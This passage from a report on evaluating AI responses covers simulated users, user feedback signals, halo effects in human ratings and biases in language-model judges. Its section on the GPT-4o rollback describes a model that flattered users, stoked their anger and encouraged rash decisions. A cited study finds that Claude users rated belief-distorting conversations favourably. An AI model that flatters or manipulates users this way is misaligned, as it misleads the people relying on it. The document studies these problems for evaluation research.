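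VagueBench, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), tests whether a model can discover the user's purpose. A simulated user has a list of hidden wishes and details but reveals each one only when the model asks about it. For example, the simulated user won't mention the city or the occasion unless asked. Real users often volunteer more, so the benchmark measures how well a model asks questions more than how a typical conversation would go.

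There is some evidence that knowing the user's full purpose makes a judge more accurate. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a language model plays a user, asks an AI agent to do a task on a computer, and then rates the result against everything that user needed. Its ratings separated successful from failed attempts better than the ratings of a model judge outside the conversation.

This method's main weakness is that somebody has to write the purpose down. If the payroll employee also forgets to mention the renewals to the evaluator, the hidden intent will have the same gap as the prompt. If the evaluator invents the intent, the score measures how well a response served an imaginary user.

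### Counting what users do

Evaluators can also infer whether a response served its purpose from what the user did next. Arena, for example, uses corrections and downloads in its Agent Arena ranking.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) makes the user's follow-up messages part of the score. It replays recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, using a new agent and a simulated version of the original programmer. A model judge scores how well the new agent met the programmer's goals, and the benchmark adjusts this score, s, for the number of messages the user had to send after the opening request:

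adjusted score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

n_real is the number of follow-up messages in the recorded session, and n_sim is the number in the replay. Suppose a new agent has a success score of 0.8, but the simulated user sends five follow-ups where the real one sent two. The adjusted score is 0.8 × 3/6, or 0.4.

More messages can mean more work for the user, but they can also be a sign of interest. Lee and colleagues counted queries in two of their tasks and interpreted the counts in opposite ways. In question answering, they took fewer queries to mean that people had found the answer efficiently. In the crosswords, which people also do for fun, they took more queries to mean that people were willing to keep using the model.

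Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to interpret, but most users never leave one. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) examined 8,880 customer support conversations at a consumer goods company, and only 537 customers, about 6%, had rated theirs. A language model estimated satisfaction from the transcripts, and its estimates correlated at about 0.65 with the ratings customers gave. Its average estimate was 3.62 for customers who left a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't. A company that looked only at the ratings would probably think its customers were happier than they were.

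### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

A serious objection to relying on users is that they may reward a model for telling them what they want to hear. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

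According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it decided to trust the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block future releases over problems of this kind even when user tests looked good.

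The episode is strong evidence against using quick reactions as the main measure of quality, but much weaker evidence against judging responses by the user's purpose, because people can enjoy a response that doesn't help them. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound before investing their savings may like hearing that it is brilliant, but they asked to find out about any flaws. A judge with a written statement of that purpose would give empty praise a low score. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the problem, also says that one default personality can't suit everyone's preferences, which is a reason to pay more attention to individual users.

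Asking users again later would catch only some of these cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the user's values or actions did appear to have been distorted, but still above average when the user had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because people who have been misled don't know it.

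### What users can't judge

The crossword task in HALIE shows the same problem with factual errors. Lee and colleagues had 350 crowd workers solve puzzles with help from one of the four models, then rate its helpfulness separately from its fluency. Users clearly preferred TextDavinci, but those who used it filled in significantly more correct letters on only one of the five puzzles. On another, they did worse than people with other models and still rated it as more helpful. The researchers suspect that confident, fluent mistakes partly explain this. One user, for example, received an answer from TextBabbage that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup.

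Outside raters wouldn't necessarily have done better, since the crowd workers in the imitation study also missed confidently stated errors. A sensible approach is to have the user judge whether a response suits their purpose and to check whether it is true with an expert or an answer key.

Users may also not know what they want. Some leave details out of a prompt to save time, but Malaviya and colleagues note that others are unsure what they are looking for. One of the students who tried MyScholarQA said it captured something they had in mind but hadn't expressed. Participants in the main study also had to predict whether a report would help their research, which is difficult in an interview.

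Balepur and colleagues suggest following users for longer and recording signs of real usefulness, such as time taken and which citations they open. The payroll employee could judge the comparison far better after the renewals than on first reading it. But late ratings can also mislead, because a client may renew or leave for reasons unrelated to the report.

### Whether simulated users can replace real ones

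Many recent benchmarks use a language model to play the user. This is much cheaper than recruiting people and easier to repeat, but the simulated user may behave like a language model rather than a person.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar in style, and they rarely showed the frustration or ambiguity of real users. AI agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. More capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically.

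In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Their human participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so an evaluator can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

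Better simulators may reduce these problems. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on mathematics or a document. Simulators with profiles of real users, including the users' backgrounds and how they wrote messages, gave the assistants ratings that had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. That is high enough to help compare assistants on similar tasks.

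The judges in the MyScholarQA study also had detailed information about each person, yet they couldn't predict which items that person would dislike. Predicting one researcher's reaction to one suggestion is harder than recognising a generally good maths tutor, because it depends more on individual taste. Balepur and colleagues recommend using simulated users and model judges for early checks, such as whether citations are accurate, and then testing with real users to find the faults those checks miss.

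## Whether people can rate intent match and fluency separately

Separate scores for intent match and fluency are useful only if raters can judge the two qualities separately. A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a response, or of one of its qualities, influences the rater's other scores. For example, a rater impressed by the prose of Response X might give it a 3 for intent match, even though it deserves a 1 because clients aren't allowed to see the memo.

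Halo effects are hard to detect because scores for intent match and fluency can correlate even without them. A strong model usually understands requests well and writes well, so even a perfect rater would give it high scores for both. The most useful studies therefore change one quality while holding the other constant, or ask raters the same questions in different ways.

### Adequacy and fluency in translation

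Long before today's chatbots, machine translation researchers asked judges to rate meaning and fluency separately, usually on two five-point scales. The adequacy scale measured how much of the meaning of a human translation also appeared in the machine's version (all, most, much, little or none). The fluency scale ran from flawless to incomprehensible English. Adequacy is narrower than intent match, because every translation has much the same purpose, but rating either one requires a judge to set the wording aside.

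Callison-Burch and colleagues used both scales in their 2007 study of translation between English and German, Spanish, French and Czech. More than 100 people, mostly volunteers and contestants, spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgements. About 35,500 of these were adequacy or fluency scores, and the rest came from ranking whole sentences or short phrases. Some items came up twice, which showed how consistent each judge was:

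| Task | Two judges gave the same verdict | Kappa between judges | Kappa for one judge, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy score | 38.0% | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Fluency score | 40.0% | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Ranking sentences | 58.2% | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Ranking phrases | 69.3% | 0.540 | 0.738 |

Even individual judges were often inconsistent in their scoring, partly because they hadn't been told how many grammatical errors separate a 3 from a 4, so many made up their own rules. Two judges can also give different scores but agree about which translation is better. When the researchers used the scores only to determine which of two translations each judge preferred, kappa rose to 0.307 for adequacy and 0.281 for fluency. The gap between scoring and ranking sentences is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

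Low agreement doesn't show that judges confused the two qualities. For that, Callison-Burch and colleagues relied on the correlation between them. They ranked the competing systems by adequacy and again by fluency, and compared the rankings with Spearman's formula:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. For example, when five systems translated German news into English, the two rankings were identical except that the universities of Catalonia and Edinburgh swapped second and third place. Each moved by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Across 12 translation tasks, ρ ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. The researchers suspected that people struggle to separate adequacy from fluency and that the distinction "might be false".

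The evidence is too weak to show that people can't rate intent match and fluency separately. Each correlation compares rankings of five to eight systems and doesn't show how judges scored individual sentences. If the better systems were better at both, the rankings would match even if every judge kept the two qualities completely separate.

The same data contain some weak evidence that judges did distinguish fluency from adequacy. Saarland University's system averaged higher for fluency than for adequacy in all ten tasks it entered. On French news, for instance, it averaged 0.372 for fluency and 0.280 for adequacy after adjustment for each judge's habits, while the best-ranked system averaged 0.596 and 0.575. Such a consistent gap is hard to explain if judges were just giving both the same score, although it could partly reflect a narrower spread of fluency scores.

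The layout of the task also made a halo effect more likely. Judges gave both scores together, with the original sentence and a human translation in view, so someone who had just noticed a mistranslation could easily have lowered the fluency score too.

The study still influenced later practice. Its researchers recommended ranking, which was the official method of the annual translation contest from 2008 to 2016 (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018, *Fluency Over Adequacy*). In 2017 the contest returned to scores, using a 100-point scale adjusted for each judge's generosity. It measured only adequacy, because earlier work had found that adequacy and fluency scores were highly correlated.

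### Asking the questions separately

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested whether the layout was the cause. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into short texts. Three crowd workers rated each output on informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the data), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and overall quality.

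In one version of the task, workers saw the data and answered all three questions together. In the other, each question was a task of its own, and workers judging naturalness didn't see the data. The researchers tried an ordinary six-point scale and also their own method, RankME, in which workers compare several outputs and give a text twice the number if it seems twice as good. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated:

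| Pair of scores | Six-point scale: together | Six-point scale: separately | RankME: together | RankME: separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and overall quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and overall quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The correlation between naturalness and overall quality vanished when workers answered the questions separately. A calculation suggests that most of the original 0.54 was a halo effect. Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything, as long as a rater's errors on one scale are unrelated to the same rater's errors on the other:

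observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

When workers used the six-point scale for all three questions at once, their agreement with one another, an estimate of reliability, was only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. With reliability that low, scores for naturalness and quality could correlate at only about 0.04 even if the two were identical. Differences between the texts therefore can't explain the observed correlation of 0.54. Each worker must have given similar scores on both scales because of a personal overall impression.

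With RankME and separate questions, agreement rose to 0.42 for naturalness and 0.68 for quality. The formula would then allow a correlation of up to 0.53, so noisy ratings alone don't explain the observed −0.04. The result is still strange, because the definition of overall quality that workers received included fluency. Workers who could see the data apparently judged quality almost entirely on content.

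The last row of the table is the most relevant to intent match because it compares naturalness, another name for fluency, with informativeness, which is close to adequacy. The two barely correlated even when workers rated them together, so this experiment found a halo effect between fluency and overall quality but very little between fluency and content. Informativeness is unusually easy to judge, though, because a worker can check off the facts one by one, while a rater judging whether a competitor analysis suits a client has no such list.

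The experiment also changed two things at once, so it can't show whether separating the questions or hiding the data helped more. Novikova and colleagues suspect that informativeness and quality stayed linked because workers saw the data when rating both, which would make hiding the data the more important change. The organisers of a contest between 20 such systems and a baseline took both precautions, as *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes.

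### Trust in fluent mistakes

People may be able to tell fluency from accuracy and still care much more about fluency. Martindale and Carpuat studied this by showing 89 American adults five machine translations of news passages, one after another. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their ratings.

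Everyone saw the same translations except for the fourth. It was another good one for 29 people (the control group), fluent but misleading for 28, and clumsy but closer to the right meaning for 32. The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, although trust recovered as soon as people saw another good translation. The misleading one cut trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Trust in the misleading translation itself went from 3.00 to 3.11 after people saw the human version.

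The researchers had expected the opposite result, since people who find out that a system has misled them might trust it less. But the pilot used only one example of each kind of error, and it didn't check whether people had understood the human translation well enough to notice the contradiction. The clumsy translation was also so hard to follow that half of the otherwise successful participants failed a simple question about its meaning. Participants may reasonably have lost trust because they couldn't understand it. The group that saw the misleading translation also started with a better opinion of machine translation (57% positive, compared with 31% in the group that saw the clumsy one).

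Martindale and Carpuat report that only 434 of 43,911 machine-translated segments from the 2016 contest, or 0.99%, were fluent but misleading. This helps to explain the high correlations between fluency and adequacy scores in translation studies, since judges seldom have reason to score the two very differently when so few texts read well but get the meaning wrong.

### Helpfulness and coherence in chatbot responses

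Polished responses that miss the point are a bigger concern with chatbots. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings that NVIDIA collected for training reward models. Most prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. About 1,000 annotators, who hadn't written the prompts, scored two responses to each prompt from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Helpfulness is the closest of the five to intent match.

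The first ratings were inconsistent, so the researchers and their contractor clarified the instructions. They settled, for example, whether coherence covered earlier turns of the conversation and how to score helpfulness when a request was unclear. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest sets of scores when a response had up to five. Finally, they dropped responses on which annotators still differed by more than two points for helpfulness. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations. The kappas here use quadratic weights:

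| Quality | Kappa: first ratings | Kappa: after improvements | Kappa: after final filter | Average score | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

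Part of the rise in agreement came from the filtering itself, because keeping the three closest scores out of five makes the remaining scores agree better. The final filter used only the helpfulness scores, which tends to raise kappa more for helpfulness and closely related attributes. The rise from 0.465 to 0.791 therefore doesn't show the effect of clearer instructions alone.

Nor does the low kappa for coherence show that annotators found it harder to judge. With an average of 3.64 out of 4, coherence has a strong ceiling effect. Quadratic weighted kappa is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, with the rest coming from disagreement between raters:

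kappa ≈ variation between responses / (variation between responses + disagreement between raters)

The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence, so their variances were 1.61 and 0.42. Kappa was 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.428 for coherence, which means disagreement between raters contributed a variance of 0.34 for helpfulness (1.61 × (1 − 0.791)) and 0.24 for coherence (0.42 × (1 − 0.428)). Annotators therefore disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness, measured in points on the scale. Kappa was lower for coherence because the responses hardly differed in coherence, so disagreement made up a larger share of the variance.

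A ceiling on a rating scale also lowers correlations. Suppose five responses are each a little less helpful and a little less coherent than the one before. Their helpfulness scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the first four are all coherent enough for full marks, so the coherence scores are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. Helpfulness and coherence decline together, yet the correlation between the scores is only 0.71 because the coherence scores don't reflect the differences among the first four responses.

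The correlation of 0.50 between coherence and helpfulness is poor evidence that annotators rated the two separately. Correcting for unreliable ratings would raise it to about 0.6 if it was calculated from averages of three annotators' scores, and higher if it was calculated from single ratings. Some of the correlation could be a halo effect, and some could be real, since a response that contradicts itself is less useful. In the first HelpSteer collection, where responses were less uniformly coherent, the correlation was 0.63.

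Correctness is more worrying because its correlation with helpfulness, 0.94, is slightly above the maximum the formula gives if annotators' errors are unrelated. Averages of three annotators with a kappa of 0.79 have a reliability of about 0.92, so that maximum is also about 0.92. Kappa only approximates reliability, so the small excess is weak evidence, but it suggests that annotators who overrated a response's correctness also tended to overrate its helpfulness. The correlation was 0.85 in the earlier collection, and Wang and colleagues explain the rise more favourably, saying that factual accuracy matters more once almost every response is coherent, though both explanations could be right.

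### Mismatched responses and confident mistakes

The experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) are more informative than correlations, which have too many possible explanations. Crowd workers read chatbot responses to requests for article summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error, including bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance, factual errors and self-contradiction. A different group gave each response an overall score.

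The researchers then mixed in some mismatched responses, which the same model had written for a different prompt. A guide to making sloe gin is irrelevant to someone who asked for a product description, but the mismatch doesn't make it less true. The instructions told workers to count correct information as factually accurate even if it was irrelevant.

Workers noticed the mismatched responses, rating them below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked them down for irrelevance but not for repetition or formatting. However, they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, which the mismatch couldn't have caused. This is good evidence of a halo effect that persists even when workers are explicitly told to judge each quality separately. It affected the qualities that take effort to check. Repetition is visible on the page, but workers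 who don't look up a fact have to guess, and they tend to guess low when the response is obviously bad.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or authoritatively. Because a change in tone might also change how many errors a response contained, they checked 300 examples themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses in which crowd workers and the researchers found each error:

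| Tone | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Irrelevance: workers | Irrelevance: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

The authoritative responses contained the most factual errors, but the workers found the fewest errors in them, about a tenth as many as the researchers did. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone and knew what they were testing, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by sampling error.

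Tone had no significant effect on how well workers judged relevance. This is encouraging for rating intent match separately, but these prompts stated the whole task, and relevance meant little more than staying on topic. The result may not hold when a prompt doesn't state its purpose.

The researchers largely did not test fluency. They left grammatical errors out of the experiment on tone because these turned up in only about 1% of responses. Workers who had just gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of workers who hadn't. An evaluator who wants an overall judgement unaffected by questions about errors should therefore collect it before asking them, or from different people.

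### Experts and crowd workers

Training may help raters rate qualities separately. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers and three experts rate the same summaries, which 16 systems had produced from 100 news articles. The experts had all written about automatic summarisation, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups used the same instructions and the same four five-point scales.

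Three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace show how differently the groups used the scales:

| Fault in the summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| None | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Unclear pronouns and factual errors | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Unclear pronouns and factual errors | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
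| Repeated words and phrases | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Repeated words and phrases | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The last summary says that someone caught the incident "on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but full marks for consistency, since the repetition doesn't make it false. The crowd workers' four scores were all within 0.4 of each other. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the contrast, but the pattern held more widely. The spread of the crowd workers' scores looked similar for all four criteria, and the researchers suspect that the workers' general opinion of each summary influenced every score.

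The experts also distinguished fluency from coherence when comparing whole systems. They gave Fast-abs-rl 4.50 for fluency but only 2.38 for coherence, because its sentences were fine individually but didn't build on one another. GPT-2 scored lower on fluency (3.97) but much higher on coherence (3.63).

The crowd workers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in their first round. But the average scores of the two groups had a correlation close to zero, so the crowd workers were agreeing on something other than what the experts were rating, and choosing raters by agreement alone would have favored the wrong group. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see one another's scores. This made the data cleaner, but 0.71 doesn't measure how much the three experts agree when they rate independently.

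Later work supports the preference for experts. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that SummEval's experts agreed with one another far more than its crowd workers did in how they ranked the systems for relevance. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, had its own annotators rate the same four criteria, and their agreement was about zero. The annotators struggled to tell the criteria apart, so the researchers kept only coherence and consistency.

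However, experts in summarising don't necessarily know what a particular reader wants. Even after the second round, they disagreed most about relevance and coherence. Relevance is the closest of the four criteria to intent match, and which parts of an article are important depends on the reader.

### Hiding the prompt until raters have judged the prose

An evaluator can hide information that might sway raters instead of relying on training. In Xenos and colleagues' study of activation steering, raters scored a response's fluency before they saw the user's instruction. They then moved through two more screens and couldn't go back. On one, they saw the instruction and judged whether the response was related to it. On the other, they rated how strongly a given concept, such as islands, appeared in it.

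The raters also had to pass two checks. They had to give 0 for fluency to a response that repeated the same sentence three times, and 0 for a concept that a translation answer didn't mention. The instructions covered likely confusions in detail, telling raters to ignore bullet points when judging fluency and to give full credit for a concept even if it didn't belong in the response. Xenos and colleagues report that without that last rule, raters consistently marked down a concept for being out of place, confusing its presence with its relevance.

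Under these conditions, raters' scores for the three qualities moved in different directions. On 97% of instructions, raters judged that responses steered with the researchers' method expressed the concept at least as well as unsteered ones. But they rated the unsteered response higher for relevance on 41% of instructions and for fluency on 33%. Someone scoring on a single general impression would have been unlikely to produce that pattern.

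The study had no comparison group that saw everything at once, so it can't show how much the staged screens helped. Raters also scored relevance only by topic, with instructions to ignore whether the answer was correct, complete or useful.

A more basic limitation is that the order of the screens protects only the fluency score. Raters have already read and scored the prose when they judge relevance, so good writing could still raise the later scores and hide a failure to match the user's intent.

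Raters also gave 228 of the 296 responses (77%) the top score for fluency, which leaves few cases in which they could have shown that they recognised weak prose.

### Which agreement figures are comparable

The studies that report agreement for both content and prose use different statistics:

| Ratings | Statistic | Content | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, 2007 | Plain kappa | Adequacy: 0.226 | Fluency: 0.250 |
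| Texts from data, questions together | Intraclass correlation | Informativeness: 0.72 | Naturalness: 0.11 |
| Texts from data, questions separate | Intraclass correlation | Informativeness: 0.82 | Naturalness: 0.42 |
| Chatbot responses, first ratings | Quadratic weighted kappa | Helpfulness: 0.465 | Coherence: 0.169 |
| Chatbot responses, after filtering | Quadratic weighted kappa | Helpfulness: 0.791 | Coherence: 0.428 |
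| Steered responses, staged screens | Gwet's AC2 | Topic relevance: 0.796 | Fluency: 0.780 |

Comparisons across a row are fairly safe, but those down a column are safe only within one study. AC2 penalizes near misses and tightly clustered scores much less than plain kappa does, so the fluency figures of 0.250 and 0.780 don't show that staged screens tripled agreement.

The choice between plain kappa and AC2 makes a large difference for the fluency scores from the staged study. Two raters gave the same score 71.1% of the time. If each gives the top score to 77% of responses, they would agree by chance at least 0.77 × 0.77, or 59.3%, of the time. Plain kappa would then be at most (0.711 − 0.593) / (1 − 0.593), or 0.29, while the AC2 for the same ratings was 0.780. The AC2 figures come from only 94 responses, because most of the 296 had a single rater.

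The table leaves out SummEval's alphas of 0.49 and 0.71 because they combine all four criteria. It also leaves out the agreement figures from Hosking and colleagues, which range from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, because they are based on yes/no questions and use AC1, a relative of AC2.

Raters didn't agree much more about the prose than about the content in any of these rows, and in four of them they agreed much less, even though judging fluency requires only the text. Ceiling effects explain some of this. Another likely reason is that raters can often check content against something, such as the data or the original article, while people's standards for good prose are more personal.

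### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies varied intent match and fluency independently and measured both. An evaluator could do so by writing four versions of each response. For the payroll request, these would be a comparison for clients and a memo for sales managers, each written once in polished prose and once in slightly clumsy prose with the same content. Raters would read the prompt and a note from the real user about the upcoming renewals, so they wouldn't have to guess the purpose.

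Polishing a text without changing its content shouldn't affect its score for intent match, so any change measures the halo effect directly:

halo effect = average intent score of polished versions − average intent score of clumsy versions

Suppose raters give the client comparison 4.2 for intent match when it is polished and 3.8 when it is clumsy, and give the memo 1.6 and 1.2. The polished versions average 2.9 and the clumsy versions average 2.5, so the halo effect is 0.4 points. Subtracting the memo's average fluency score from the client comparison's measures the effect in the other direction, since changing the audience shouldn't affect fluency.

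The evaluator would randomly assign raters to groups. Some would score both intent match and fluency on one screen, some would score fluency before seeing the prompt, and others would score only one quality. If polished writing raised intent scores in the one-screen group but not among people who scored only intent match, using different raters for each quality would solve the problem. If it raised intent scores equally in every group, rearranging the questions wouldn't help, because reading good prose would be enough to sway a rater. The evaluator would then have to give raters a plain list of each response's contents, or use yes/no questions that leave less room for impressions.

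Another group could rate the responses without seeing the user's note. If raters judge by the quality of the writing when they don't know the user's purpose, the halo effect should be larger in that group.

The clumsy versions would have to convey the same information as the polished ones, and an independent group should confirm this first. In the translation pilot, the clumsy text was so hard to understand that its meaning suffered, and a response that the user can't follow does match the user's intent less well. If scores for a given version typically vary by about one point, detecting a halo effect of 0.2 points would take roughly 400 independent ratings of polished versions and 400 of clumsy ones in each group. Those ratings should cover many different requests, because one payroll example can't represent them all.

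## Whether language model judges can keep the qualities apart

An evaluator can give a model judge each question separately, hide the prompt from it and repeat this thousands of times, which would be expensive with people. These steps don't guarantee that a judge told to score fluency will ignore other qualities. In the payroll case, the judge might lower Response X's fluency score because the memo addresses the wrong readers, or raise its score for intent match because the prose is good.

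Discriminant validity is measurement researchers' term for the ability to tell one quality from another. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that early studies mostly checked whether a judge's scores correlate with people's, rather than testing for this ability. Because good models tend to do well on every quality, a judge could pass that check by giving each response one overall score and repeating it for every quality.

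### Damaging one quality at a time

The most direct test is to damage one quality of a text and see which scores fall. Hu and colleagues did this with 1,000 good texts, such as summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. GPT-4 damaged each text in 18 ways, including the swapped sentences and inverted word order in the story about Josh's tablet. The judges then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria, one at a time. A fault should lower the score for the quality it damages and for any broader quality that includes it, but not change the other scores. Forty annotators checked a sample, and when they had detailed definitions, their verdicts matched the expected pattern 94.4% of the time.

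The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on four of the criteria. Adequacy is a broad score for content.

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Inverted word order | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Facts contradicted | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.18 |

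A text that wrongly says Brian recommends Apple is as fluent as the original, but contradictions of this kind lowered fluency scores more than twice as much as inverted word order did. Swapping the sentences should have lowered coherence scores, but it barely changed any score.

Flaws in the prose affected content scores much less than flaws in content affected prose scores. Spelling mistakes lowered adequacy by 0.76, about a quarter of the drop that contradicted facts caused. This pattern is less of a problem for an evaluator who cares mainly about intent match, because a judge that followed it would underrate X's prose rather than overlook its wrong audience. But Hu and colleagues only damaged texts, so their results don't show whether unusually good prose raises a content score.

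GPT-4 detected damage relevant to the criterion more reliably than GPT-3.5, but was also more influenced by unrelated damage. Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for judging, barely distinguished the criteria.

Better definitions did little to help the judges keep the qualities apart. GPT-3.5's scores followed nearly the same pattern whether the prompt defined fluency in detail or just named it. Even when the researchers left the criterion blank, the judges reacted to bad grammar and contradictions, which suggests that the models penalise these by default.

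Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, found much the same on eight sets of human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with people's at 0.414 when the prompt asked about quality in general. Naming the criterion raised this to 0.468, and adding a full rubric raised it only to 0.469. Some smaller models gained more from the rubric. Llama 3 8B's correlation, for example, rose from 0.294 to 0.352.

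If a judge relies mostly on the name of a criterion, researchers may not notice that their definitions differ. Chehbouni and colleagues compare three studies that tested judges on SummEval's fluency ratings. One study used its own definition of fluency, another gave none, and the third used SummEval's definition but described the lowest score to the judge as "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech.

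All of these judges are now old. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and found that the wording of the prompt now matters a good deal. When the models marked answers to questions as right or wrong, detailed prompts cut their leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

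Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that model judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate. Their study shows that newer judges respond to a rubric, but its tasks were sentiment, toxicity and factual accuracy, so it does not show that these judges can score fluency without considering content.

### Polished responses that miss the instruction

Researchers can also test whether judges give undeserved credit for good prose. LLMBar, a benchmark from 2023, contains 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't, but may have a misleading appeal, such as a more engaging tone. The judge has to pick the one that follows the instruction. Even the best judges of the time had plenty of room for improvement on this task.

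This design has a big advantage over comparing judges with ordinary human preferences, because people can also be swayed by polished writing, while the right answer here depends only on the instruction. But a wrong choice doesn't show whether the judge failed to detect that a response missed the instruction, or detected it and still chose the better-written response.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias across whole benchmarks. They built SOS-Bench, a large collection of more concrete tests, to check whether the models that judges prefer also do better on those tests. They report that judges' preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

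The instruction-following result is the most relevant to intent match. A judge's preference for a model's responses gave no reason to expect that the model would follow instructions better. Part of this gap may not be a flaw in the judge, since a response can be more useful in ways that a test of explicit instructions doesn't measure. That explanation is less convincing for safety and factual accuracy.

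More recent models still have this problem in some settings. *Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, compared judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash with people on conversations among several speakers. Agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of only about 0.11 to 0.17. Group conversation is unusually hard to judge because it involves several personalities and no single goal, and low agreement doesn't by itself show that style was the cause. The rubric studies found that the same generation of judges does far better on narrow yes/no items.

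### Scores that move together

Damaging texts or writing misleading pairs takes a lot of work. An easier test measures how closely a judge's scores for different criteria correlate, using scores the evaluator already has.

Hu and colleagues first compared GPT-3.5's scores for SummEval's four criteria with those of human experts. The model's scores for the different criteria were much more strongly correlated with one another than the experts' scores were. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different criterion better than their scores for the same one. The researchers also found that its explanations mentioned qualities other than the one being scored.

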